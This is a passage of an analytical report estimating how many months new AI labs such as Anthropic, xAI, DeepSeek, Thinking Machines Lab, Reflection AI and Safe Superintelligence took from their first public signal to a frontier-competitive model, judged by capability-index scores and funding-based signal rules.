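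Counting models without a score would also shorten the lead times under the loose test. Claude, Grok-1, Inflection-1 and DeepSeek's general 67-billion-parameter model, published in November 2023, might all have scored between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In that case, the lead times would be 26 months for Anthropic, 8 for xAI, 14 for Inflection and 7 for DeepSeek, and the median for all six labs would fall to 11 months. Moonshot's 28 months could also be too long, because Epoch AI has not scored anything the company released before Kimi K2.

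A more demanding approach requires a model to pass at every score in its 90 per cent interval, and treats the frontier's own scores as exact. Only three of the labs have ever passed the strict test this way: Anthropic with Claude 2 after 30 months, xAI with Grok 3 after 23, and DeepSeek with its reasoning model R1 after 21. Mistral Large 2's result is especially doubtful, because at the bottom of its interval it would be 16 months behind and fail even the loose test.

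All five labs released a model that was weaker or unscored before the one that ended their strict lead time. The interval between the two releases was 4 months for Anthropic, 9 for xAI, 10 for Mistral, 14 for DeepSeek and 27 for Moonshot. For the typical lab, about half of the lead time remained when the public could first try one of its models.

### xAI and the choice of endpoint

xAI's lead time is 8, 17 or 23 months, depending on which Grok model ends it.

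| Endpoint | Date | Months from Nevada company formation | Months from public launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1, limited beta | 4 November 2023 | 8 | 4 |
| Grok-1, open to all subscribers to X's highest tier | 7 December 2023 | 9 | 5 |
| Grok-2, beta | August 2024 | 17 | 13 |
| Grok 3 | 18 February 2025 | 23 | 19 |

The 8-month figure shows how fast a well-funded newcomer can release a chatbot to the public, but it is weak evidence of how fast one can reach the frontier. According to Timelines Wiki, xAI called Grok-1 "the best we could do with 2 months of training". In August 2023 the company had completed an internal model, Grok-0, which came close to Meta's Llama 2-70B on several benchmarks. Epoch AI scores Llama 2-70B at 113.6. If Grok-1 was somewhat better than Llama 2-70B, it fell in the gap below GPT-4 and was nearly eight months behind, which meets the loose test but not the strict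 one.

Grok-2 is the first xAI model with a score, but the version scored is from December 2024. If the August version was equally good, it was the best public model in the world by less than a point, which is hard to believe when the error interval runs from 125.8 to 131.9. At the bottom of that interval, the August release would have been 17 months behind. xAI claimed at launch that Grok-2 beat Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on some benchmarks, but Timelines Wiki notes that it published no paper or outside validation. The 17-month lead time is therefore the best estimate under both tests, but it is uncertain.

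Grok 3 is a much clearer case. Its score of 139.1 puts it two months behind OpenAI's o1, and even the bottom of its interval is only five months behind the frontier. xAI claimed that Grok 3 outperformed o1 in mathematics, science and coding, but Epoch AI puts o1 more than three points higher on the general index. An OpenAI researcher accused xAI of inflating its results by giving its own model several attempts and counting the majority answer, which xAI denied.

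Release dates in a database can also be later than the date a model first became available. Epoch AI dates the scored version of Grok-2 to four months after the first beta, and Grok 3 to April 2025, seven weeks after subscribers could first use it. Using those dates would lengthen xAI's lead time from 17 to 21 months for Grok-2 and from 23 to 25 months for Grok 3.

### DeepSeek and the choice of starting point

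The date of DeepSeek's first competitive model is fairly clear, since V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025 came out less than a month apart. Its starting date is harder to determine because the algorithmic trading firm High-Flyer had built a large cluster of Nvidia chips for its own use before it announced a lab for general AI research.

| Starting point | Date | Months to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
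| High-Flyer begins its large cluster | 2021 | 36–47 |
| High-Flyer announces the lab | April 2023 | 20 |
| DeepSeek's company registration | July 2023 | 17 |
| DeepSeek's first model | November 2023 | 14 |

April 2023 is the right start for measuring how much notice the public had, because a hedge fund that buys chips for trading is not yet forming a lab. But 20 months is too short an estimate of how long a similar project would take from scratch, because it leaves out the time High-Flyer spent buying the hardware, building the cluster and learning to run it. A company without a rich parent company would have had to do all of this after its launch.

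DeepSeek's lead time could easily have been much shorter. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, scored 124.6. The frontier had passed that level almost 14 months earlier with GPT-4, so DeepSeek-V2 narrowly failed the loose test. Another 1.7 points, well within the margin of error, would have put it just above GPT-4 and moved its reference date to the release of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It would then have been about two months behind and passed the strict test, giving DeepSeek a lead time of 13 months.

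### Claude's release delay

Anthropic's lead time is among the longest partly because the company decided to wait. Anthropic writes in *Core views on AI safety* that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. Perrigo gives a slightly later date, writing that the company had just finished training a new chatbot in the summer of 2022. In his account, Amodei decided not to release the chatbot, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later.

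The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic refers to the first version and Perrigo may be describing an improved one. Anthropic released Claude publicly on 14 March 2023, which was between 9 and 13 months after training ended if it ended in the spring, and about six and a half months after if it ended in late August. These figures apply to Claude as a project, since the version that went on sale may have had further training.

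| | Trained in spring 2022 | Trained by late August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First signal to trained model | 14–17 months | 20 months |
| Trained model to public release | 9–13 months | 6.5 months |
| First signal to public release | 26 months | 26 months |

Anthropic had a working Claude 14 to 20 months after its first signal, about as long as Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek took to release their first models that passed the strict test. A government that wanted to act before Claude existed would have had at most 20 months, even if it had taken the lab seriously from the first signal.

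Amodei said Anthropic waited because a release could set off a race. He told Perrigo he suspected it was the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut". NDTV reported that he gave the same explanation on a podcast in February 2026. All of these accounts come from Anthropic or its staff, and the story supports the company's reputation for caution. The timing has some outside support. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) names Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo as partners that had been testing the model for several months, and quotes people at all three praising it. Claude must therefore have been usable well before March, though the testing does not confirm a date as early as spring 2022.

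Waiting also made Claude less competitive. Anthropic says it began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed, which implies that the company believed Claude was ahead in 2022. If Anthropic had released it that summer, Claude might have been the most capable public model, but it came out on the same day as GPT-4.

Claude's capability on that day is uncertain because it has no ECI score and the launch announcement contains no benchmark results. If it was at least as good as the GPT-3.5 model used in ChatGPT, it was less than four months behind and would pass both tests. That is plausible, because Claude 2 scored six and a half points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo four months later. But without published results for the first Claude, Claude 2 is the safer endpoint.

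### Inflection's exit

Inflection AI announced itself in March 2022 with a prominent founder, Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind. It released Inflection-2 in November 2023. In March 2024, Suleyman and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, and the remaining company stopped trying to build frontier models for the public.

Whether Inflection counts as a success depends on the test. If Inflection-2 scored between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the model was about eight months behind, and the lab passed the loose test after 20 months. To pass the strict test, Inflection-2 would have had to beat GPT-4. Under that test, Inflection was a false alarm, because the lab effectively ended 24 months after its first signal without a competitive model.

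An authority that had prepared for Inflection as an independent developer would have had to start again in March 2024. Some of its work would still have been useful, because the same people went on building models, with far more computing power, at a company regulators already knew.

### What separated the fast labs from the slow ones

Having chips early helped labs release a first model quickly. xAI and DeepSeek both had backers with money and computing power, and both released a first model within eight months. xAI's founder was wealthy enough that it could skip the usual wait for investors. It first disclosed outside investment, of $134.7 million, in December 2023, a month after Grok-1 came out. But early chips did not make either lab competitive at once. DeepSeek took 20 months to become competitive with a cluster already running, which is longer than the typical path, even though that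 path includes a wait for chips.

xAI's later progress depended on a bigger cluster. Timelines Wiki dates the start of Grok 3's training to 23 July 2024, on the company's new cluster in Memphis. The model came out almost seven months later, which matches the three months of pretraining and four of later work on the typical path. Musk had expected it by December.

An experienced team seems to have mattered at least as much. Perrigo reports that Amodei and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI and that seven more of its staff followed soon after. According to Anthropic, the team had worked on GPT-3, on training models with human feedback, and on scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more data and computing power. This work involved most of the skills needed to build an assistant like Claude. Mistral's three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and two of them had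 worked on Meta's first Llama models. Mistral released its first model five months after its first signal, sooner than any other lab in the group.

The amount of money raised is a poorer explanation. Anthropic announced its second investment, of $580 million, in April 2022, at about the time it was training the first Claude. Anthropic said the money would pay for large-scale experimental infrastructure, so the earlier $124 million had probably paid for much of the work up to then. xAI raised its first $6 billion in May 2024, three months before Grok-2. At both labs, the largest sums arrived after the team had trained a serious model.

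The standard a model had to meet probably explains more of the difference than any of these factors. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek did much of their early work while the best models' scores were barely rising. Mistral Large 2 passed the strict test in July 2024 with a score only 1.3 points above GPT-4's, 16 months after GPT-4 came out. A year later, Kimi K2 scored 13 points more than Mistral Large 2 but passed only the loose test. If Moonshot had released it in July 2024, it would have outscored every other model by more than ten points.

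Moonshot was trying to catch a frontier that had begun to rise much faster, so its 34 months don't show that it worked more slowly than Mistral. Moonshot has since moved ahead of Mistral. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157.3 and was a little over four months behind the frontier. Mistral's newest scored model, Mistral Medium 3.5, was released in April 2026. It scored 142.5 and was 16 months behind, so Mistral would no longer pass either test.

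## How long have labs founded since 2024 taken?

Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) are the best-known start-ups founded since 2024 to build general-purpose models. Thinking Machines passed the loose test 22 months after its first signal. Reflection probably passed it in October 2026, and SSI had released nothing by mid-November. None of the three has passed the strict test, which took the labs founded from 2021 to 2023 a median of 20 months. Meta restarted its AI work in the same period, and its new group passed the strict test in about nine months.

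### The dates and the results

| Lab | First signal | Public launch | First model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | May 2024, Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI | June 2024 | None by 14 November 2026 |
| Reflection AI | 2024, company formation | March 2025 | Beam, 16 October 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | September 2024, Mira Murati's departure from OpenAI | February 2025 | Inkling, 15 July 2026 |

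Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist and Murati its chief technology officer, so both departures made news immediately. Reflection's founding is harder to date. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* names two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, as its founders and gives the year as 2024, but doesn't give a month. Beam came 21 to 34 months after the company was founded, depending on the month. Reflection worked without publicity until 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia-backed start-up Reflection unveils open AI model to rival China offerings* (2026), and the month usually given is March.

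Reflection also changed its aim after it launched. It started with tools that automate software development, and its coding agent Asimov ran on other companies' models, according to FutureSearch, a company that publishes forecasts. In October 2025, Reflection announced in *Building Frontier Open Intelligence Accessible to All* that its "next phase" would be building open frontier models, for which it had raised $2 billion. Beam followed 12 months later. The company said it had already assembled a team and built the software for training large models, so those 12 months leave out some of the work.

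The next table applies both tests. A plus sign marks a right-censored lab, whose lead time must be longer than the figure given.

| Lab | Test | Model and release | ECI score | Months behind | Months from first signal | Months from public launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Loose | Inkling, July 2026 | 148.7 | 11.3 | 22 | 17 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Strict | None by 20 November 2026 | – | – | 26+ | 21+ |
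| Reflection AI | Loose, unconfirmed | Beam, October 2026 | none | about 11 | 21–34 | 19 |
| Reflection AI | Strict | None by mid-November 2026 | – | – | 22+ | 20+ |
| Safe Superintelligence | Both | None by 14 November 2026 | – | – | 30+ | 29+ |

### Thinking Machines Lab and Inkling

Inkling is an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, but it uses only 41 billion for any one piece of text. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a large model cheaper to run. Epoch AI gives Inkling an ECI score of 148.7. GPT-5 was the first model to reach that level, on 7 August 2025, so Inkling passed the loose test with 23 days to spare.

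That margin is too small for the result to be certain. At the bottom of its 90 per cent interval, Inkling would be 15 months behind and fail. At the top, it would be eight months behind and still fail the strict test.

A second model, Inkling-Small, makes the loose pass more secure. It has less than a third of Inkling's parameters but a higher ECI score, 150.2. Epoch AI dates both models to 15 July, but Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that Thinking Machines was still testing the smaller one the next day. It came out two weeks after Inkling, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026). That release date puts it a little under ten months behind. If Inkling's true score is too low to pass, the lead time can end with Inkling-Small instead and is still 22 months. However, Inkling-Small's interval also reaches down to a failing score, and errors in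 the two scores may well go in the same direction.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that other labs' models helped generate some of Inkling's early post-training data, and it does not claim that Inkling is the strongest model available. Independent results support that assessment. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) put it three points above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the previous best open model from a US lab. The Decoder pointed out that Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2 did as well or better on text and code for slightly less money. The day after Inkling came out, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has an ECI score almost nine points higher.

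The lab released its second-generation model Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026, less than four months after Inkling. Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 41 points at launch but has since moved its index to harder tests, so scores from different versions are not comparable. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines* lists Inkling at 12 points, Inkling-Small at 13 and Inkling 2 Small at 31.

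Inkling 2 Small almost certainly passes the loose test, which requires an ECI score above 150.3, barely more than Inkling-Small's. The strict test requires a score above 161.7, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached that level in April. Epoch AI's scores up to the start of September do not cover Inkling 2 Small, but it can be compared with Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model beats Kimi K3 on three of six coding and research benchmarks and loses on the other three. A model at Kimi K3's level would have been eight months behind in November. The benchmark results are the developer's own, so the true gap may be wider. The still smaller Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November, scored only 20 on the Artificial Analysis index.

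### Reflection AI and Beam

Reflection announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and opened a waiting list for early access. According to FutureSearch, the weights appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 16 October, which is the release date used here. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time.

Reflection's own results put Beam close to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Beam scored 80.1 and GLM-5.2 scored 81.0, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 88.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 90.6. On the coding test DeepSWE, Beam and GLM-5.2 both scored about 44, and DeepSeek's model scored 30 points higher. Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), a Japanese report, noted that no outsider had verified Beam's results when Reflection announced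 the model.

FutureSearch has since reported an independent score of about 17.7 for Beam on the current Artificial Analysis index. That is well below the 46.5 of the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but above both of the first Inkling models. Beam's score is second-hand, and Epoch AI's scores stop before Beam's release.

Beam probably passed the loose test, which required an ECI score above 150.3 in mid-October. If Beam equals GLM-5.2, which scores 152.0, it passed and was about 11 months behind. Its lead over Inkling-Small on the other index also suggests a pass, because Inkling-Small's ECI score is almost exactly at the threshold. But developers' results often overstate their models' performance, and Beam could have failed if its true score is only two points below GLM-5.2's.

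Beam falls well short of the strict test. It would have needed a score above 158.5, which is higher than Kimi K3's, and Reflection's own results show Beam well behind Kimi K3.

According to FutureSearch, Reflection first aimed to release a large open model in early 2026, then kept promising one for later in the year. If it had released a model like Beam in March, that model would have been about four or five months behind the frontier, depending on whether it scored just above or just below GPT-5 Pro. Each month a lab goes without improving puts it another month behind, unless the frontier doesn't improve either.

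### Safe Superintelligence

SSI has been silent the longest of the labs in this group. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded the company a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, according to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心. The founders announced that SSI would have one goal and one product, and would not chase frequent releases.

Investors accepted those terms. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reports that SSI has raised $7 billion in total and has just over 50 employees. Most of the money came in July 2026, when Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion and give SSI access to its Vera Rubin computing systems, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*.

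In early August, days after the Nvidia deal, Gavin Baker, an SSI investor and the founder of Atreides Management, started a rumour by saying on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just got access to the most important model of the year. He did not name it, but his firm had also invested in SSI, and people online inferred that he meant SSI's model. Andrew Curran, an AI news commentator, added that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to learn from new information after training has ended. According to 机器之心, he admitted that this was unverified.

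The story became more detailed as it spread. Globes reported that the release would come by early the next week and that SSI's model could apparently change its own weights while reading a document. The evidence Globes cited included a Toronto researcher's post about a model from a company he did not name.

FutureSearch (2026) records that by 14 November SSI had still published no model, product, paper or demonstration, and that its website had carried no news since the Nvidia announcement. If Baker had been right and the model had been competitive, SSI's lead time would have been 27 months. Instead, its lead time is right-censored at 30 months.

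FutureSearch reads the Nvidia deal as the start of a long period of scaling up, because the deal should increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. If so, SSI had not yet begun its largest training runs in the summer of 2026. But lead time ends with a public release, and SSI has not promised one before it reaches its goal. It could train a frontier-level model without releasing it, and the public record would still show no competitive model from SSI.

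### Restarts at Meta and Xiaomi

Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and released the group's first model, Muse Spark, about nine months later, on 8 April 2026. Muse Spark's ECI score of 152.6 puts it less than five months behind the frontier. It passes the strict test at every score in its 90 per cent interval. Only three of the labs founded from 2021 to 2023 have released a model that does the same.

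Before the restart, Meta had already passed the loose test with Llama 4 Maverick, which its previous group released in April 2025, a little under seven months behind. The new group also had Meta's resources, so nine months is closer to the time needed to train and finish a model than to the time needed to build a lab.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, from July 2026, scored almost two points higher, but the frontier had risen by more, so the model was nearly seven months behind and failed the strict test. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* didn't use an index, but it similarly judged the model "just months behind the frontier" and found it comparable to versions of Claude and GPT from earlier in 2026.

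Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and car maker, is harder to judge because its MiMo models have no ECI scores in the data to early August 2026. In a 7 June copy of the Artificial Analysis index, included in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), MiMo-V2.5-Pro has 53.8 points. The earliest higher-ranked model from the leading US labs is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February. By that measure, MiMo-V2.5-Pro was less than four months behind and would pass the strict test.

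MiMo-V2.5-Pro might do less well on the ECI. MiniMax-M3, another Chinese model, scored slightly higher than MiMo on the same list, but its ECI score puts it almost ten months behind. MiMo-V2.5-Pro probably passes the loose test, but whether it passes the strict one depends on which index is used. Xiaomi published its first small MiMo model in April 2025, so it took at most 13 months to get from there to a competitive model. The team must have started earlier, so its full lead time is longer by an unknown amount.

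### Have lead times grown?

| Endpoint | Labs founded 2021–2023 (months from first signal) | Thinking Machines Lab | Reflection AI | Safe Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model of any kind | 5–26, median 7.5 | 22 | 21–34 | 30+ |
| Loose test | 8–30, median 20 | 22 | 21–34, unconfirmed | 30+ |
| Strict test | 15–34, median 20 | 26+ | 22+ | 30+ |

The wait for a first model has grown most. The median for the three newer labs is at least 22 months, almost three times the earlier figure, regardless of which month Reflection's founders registered it. The older labs released weak models early and improved them in public. For Thinking Machines and probably Reflection, the first general model was also the first competitive one. Artificial Analysis notes that Thinking Machines had released research previews before Inkling, but no production language model.

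The loose test shows little change. The two-month difference is smaller than the uncertainty in several of the starting dates. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the newer labs, because the earlier medians include only labs that eventually passed, and SSI may never pass. Counted from its exit from stealth, Reflection took 19 months, one month less than the old median.

Under the strict test, lead times seem to have grown. Three of the five earlier labs passed it within 20 months, while neither Thinking Machines nor SSI has passed it after at least 26 months. With so few labs, one fast newcomer could change this conclusion. Some of the early passes, such as Mistral Large 2's, were also doubtful.

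### Money and computing power

The newer labs had far more money than the earlier ones, so a shortage of it cannot explain the longer wait. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first round in 2025, a record for a seed investment, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). That is 16 times the $124 million Anthropic launched with. Reflection has raised about $4.7 billion in all, according to Mynavi News.

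Labs did not always get chips as soon as they raised money. Reflection announced its $2 billion in funding in October 2025 but signed its largest computing contracts, with SpaceX and the cloud provider Nebius, in the summer of 2026. Those contracts are worth more than $7 billion and secure Nvidia's GB300 chips until 2029. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s to train Beam, so it may have had to wait for some of them. SSI received its promise of much more computing power more than two years after it launched.

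Larger training runs would be a natural explanation, but the published figures do not support it. A common approximation gives the size of a pretraining run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, images or sound that a model learns from. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and learned from 45 trillion tokens, according to Willison. Beam has 23 billion and learned from 23.8 trillion, according to Mynavi News. The formula gives these estimates:

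| Model | Published | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Inkling | July 2026 | about 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Beam | October 2026 | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

Inkling's pretraining used about as much compute as Mistral Large's had more than two years earlier. Beam's used less than a sixth as much as GPT-4's. Reflection's 10,500 chips would have finished Beam's pretraining in under four days if each had sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed.

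Reflection also spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with the full 10,500 chips, during which Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in nearly one million training environments. At the same assumed speed, this stage would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, several times as many as pretraining. The real figure is probably lower, because chips usually run less efficiently in reinforcement learning. Even at the high estimate, Beam's total training took only slightly more operations than GPT-4's pretraining. Reflection says that Beam's scores were still rising when the run stopped, so more time would have helped, but the length of the run explains very little of a lead time of 19 months or more.

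### The speed of the frontier

The frontier now moves much faster than it did when the earlier labs started. The best ECI score rose by 3.8 points between Mistral's founding and its passing the strict test, and by 16.5 points for DeepSeek. It rose by almost 26 points between Murati's departure and the release of Inkling. Epoch AI finds that METR's measure of task length also began rising faster in 2024, though its speedup was smaller than the ECI's.

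The frontier stood at 136.6 in September 2024. If it had then risen by 6 points a year, the pace of non-reasoning models, it would have reached roughly 147.5 by the time Inkling came out. Inkling scored 148.7, so it would have been the best model in the world.

That calculation overstates how well the newer labs have done. Inkling is a reasoning model, and Thinking Machines could draw on the same advances that had sped up the frontier. If newcomers can copy each advance a fixed number of months after it appears, they also improve faster when the frontier does, and they stay the same number of months behind. Open-weight models provide some evidence for this, since they have stayed within several months of the frontier even though it has been rising quickly.

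Copying does not help a lab that is still assembling a team or a training system. A model design that would have been six months behind in early 2026 was a year behind by the summer. Between Mistral's founding and the middle of 2024, a delay of that length barely set a lab back, because the best models hardly improved. Faster progress in the best models is therefore a good explanation for the failures on the strict test. It cannot explain why the newer labs published no weaker models along the way, since any lab can publish a weak model at any time.

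Meta's result also limits how much the speed of the frontier can explain. Its new group faced the same pace and passed the strict test in nine months. Moonshot, a start-up from the earlier group of labs, passed it in January 2026, when the frontier was also moving fast, but by then it had been training models for more than two years. A fast-moving frontier appears to be a much greater obstacle for a lab that is still building its organisation.

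### What the labs did before training a large model

The three newer labs all spent part of their time on work other than a general model for the public. SSI did so on principle. It has billions of dollars and no product to sell, so it can afford to keep researching, although Globes reports an estimate that some of its investors are pressing for signs of progress.

Thinking Machines started by selling Tinker, a service that lets customers adjust existing models to their own needs. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* calls Tinker the company's first product and lists researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley among its users. Tinker gave the lab customers and experience with post-training before it had a large model of its own. Reflection started with a coding agent and did not announce its move to general models until October 2025.

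Labs did not always wait because they preferred research to release. Reflection wanted to publish sooner but missed its own target. A weak first model was probably also much less valuable by 2026. Mistral could attract attention in 2023 with a small open model well behind the frontier because there were few good alternatives. A newcomer in 2026 had to compete with free Chinese models only months behind the frontier, so it had good reason to wait until it had something better.

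Once these labs concentrated on a general model, they worked about as fast as their predecessors. Reflection took 12 months from its change of direction to Beam, less than the typical path's 17 months, though it had done some of the preparation beforehand. Thinking Machines more than doubled its score on the Artificial Analysis index in under four months once it had a working training system. Most of the extra time seems to come before a lab commits to a large general model, when outsiders have the least reason to expect one.

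## How often do the same signals lead to nothing?

Most of the lead times above come from labs that eventually released a competitive model, which makes the early signals look more reliable than they are. In March 2023, Anthropic, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI all had prominent founders from OpenAI or Google, and each had raised at least $100 million. An outsider would have struggled to predict which would reach the frontier. By the end of August 2024, only Anthropic was still building frontier models on its own, and the leaders of Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had gone to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, respectively.

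### Adept and Character.AI

David Luan, who had worked at OpenAI and Google, launched Adept with several colleagues in April 2022. The company had $65 million and planned to build a general model that could operate software for people. It raised another $350 million in March 2023. The models it published were small, with about eight billion parameters, and none came close to the frontier. In June 2024, 26 months after the launch, Amazon hired Luan and several other founders and licensed Adept's technology. Adept said that training its own general models would have required spending much more time on fundraising.

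Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in November 2021, just after leaving Google. The company opened its chatbot, which plays invented characters, to the public in September 2022 and raised $150 million in March 2023. Millions of people used the chatbot, but the company never published benchmark results that would have allowed a proper comparison with frontier models. In August 2024, 33 months after founding the company, Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal. Character.AI then made more use of other developers' models.

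So a false alarm is not necessarily a failed business. These exits were also not independent, since Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all lost their leaders to large technology companies within about five months. Radical Ventures, an investment firm that lists 15 model developers among its holdings, treats this kind of exit as the middle scenario for a new lab. In its worst case, the money runs out and the staff leave. The firm also warns that the number of likely buyers is shrinking, because most large cloud companies already have a partner.

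Some of the labs still operating have come close to being absorbed. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2025, and one of SSI's three founders then left for Meta, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*. Thinking Machines lost two founders to OpenAI in January 2026, according to an article reposted by Low (2026). In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it, according to FutureSearch.

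### How many labs have there been?

Many research-led AI start-ups have been founded since about 2024, and the press calls them neolabs. There is no agreed list of them, and published counts differ by a factor of four.

The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (October 2026). At most ten of them (fewer than 35 per cent) had a commercial offering. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. The venture-capital firm Leonis Capital arrived at a much larger number, according to a Chinese translation of its report in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026).

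| Who counted | Neolabs | Money raised | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 29 | $23 billion | Two years |
| Radical Ventures | More than 40 | $40 billion | Three years |
| Leonis Capital | 119 | $94.3 billion | Since 2024 |

Much of the difference comes from what each count includes. Leonis counts labs working on robotics, models of the physical world and AI for science as well as general-purpose models, so many of its 119 labs fall outside this report's cohort.

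Thinking Machines has passed the loose test and Reflection probably has. If both are among The Economist's 29, the crude hit rate is 7 per cent. Two out of Leonis's 119 is less than 2 per cent. Both rates are unfairly low, because most of the labs are too young to have had a real chance and many aren't trying to build a general-purpose model. A commercial product isn't evidence of a competitive model either, since Thinking Machines had a commercial product, Tinker, nine months before Inkling came out.

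### A signal rule

A better estimate needs a rule that an observer could have applied at the time. The one used here has two conditions:

- A senior researcher or executive from a leading AI developer co-founds a lab that intends to train general-purpose models.
- The lab announces or discloses at least $100 million in new funding at one time, no later than a year after its public launch.

The first condition alone would produce far too many false alarms. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) mentions several lesser-known start-ups led by former OpenAI staff, including Worktrace AI, which aims to automate business operations. Funding alone is also a poor guide, because so much of it goes to companies that make specialised models.

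At least nine labs have met both conditions and are now more than 24 months past their first signal. The table gives the months from that signal to each lab's first passing model. For Reflection, it uses the March 2024 founding date from FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. A plus sign again marks a right-censored lab, whose figure is its age in mid-November 2026.

| Lab | Founders came from | First qualifying sum | Loose test | Strict test |
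|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | $124 million, May 2021 | 30 | 30 |
| Inflection AI | Google | $225 million, May 2022 | 20, unconfirmed | Never |
| Adept | Google | $350 million, March 2023 | Never | Never |
| Character.AI | Google | $150 million, March 2023 | Never | Never |
| Mistral AI | Google DeepMind, Meta | $113 million, June 2023 | 8 | 15 |
| xAI | Google DeepMind and others | $134.7 million, December 2023 | 17 | 17 |
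| Safe Superintelligence | OpenAI | $1 billion, September 2024 | 30+ | 30+ |
| Reflection AI | Google DeepMind | $130 million, March 2025 | 31, unconfirmed | 32+ |
| Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | $2 billion, July 2025 | 22 | 26+ |

Three of the nine (33 per cent) passed the loose test within 24 months. Counting Inflection-2, which has no ECI score, would make it four (44 per cent). Only Mistral and xAI (22 per cent) passed the strict test in that time.

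The results depend heavily on the 24-month limit. Anthropic, which became the most successful lab on the list, counts as a miss because Claude 2 came out after 30 months. With no time limit, four labs have certainly passed the loose test and two more may have. An observer who removed labs from the list after two quiet years would have dropped Anthropic shortly before it released its first model.

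These shares are probably too high. A lab that raised $100 million and then faded is easier to overlook than one that shipped a competitive model, so any lab missing from the table is more likely to be a false alarm than a success.

The rule would also have missed two of the five older labs that have passed the strict test. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot's founder came from academic research and an earlier start-up, so neither meets the first condition. The same gap may be growing in the United States. Ben Spector was a doctoral student at Stanford when he started Flapping Airplanes, which raised $180 million in January 2026, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that the company has since raised another $1 billion without a product on sale.

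### Raising the bar to $1 billion

Four labs on the list each announced at least $1 billion in funding at one time within a year of their launch: xAI, SSI, Reflection and Thinking Machines.

| Minimum sum | Labs | Loose test within 24 months | Strict test within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9 | 3 (33 per cent) | 2 (22 per cent) |
| $1 billion | 4 | 2 (50 per cent) | 1 (25 per cent) |

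With the higher bar, the hit rate rises under the loose test and hardly changes under the strict one. Because only four labs remain, one different result would change either rate by 25 percentage points, so the increase may be due to chance. The higher bar excludes three disappointments: Adept, Character.AI and Inflection, which raised $1.3 billion but only 15 months after its launch. It also excludes Anthropic and Mistral, which both reached the frontier.

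The higher sum can also come late, as it did for xAI, which announced its $6 billion round only three months before Grok-2.

A more general reason to doubt that larger sums are better evidence is that a neolab can raise a second billion without having passed any test like a drug company's clinical trials. Leonis compares the pricing of neolabs to an auction of researchers who are leaving big companies. Investors look at who the founders are and who wants to join them, and high demand for one round can justify a higher price in the next. Leonis contrasts this with biotechnology, where a drug company also spends years without revenue but has to go through defined clinical trials, and investors learn something new from each one.

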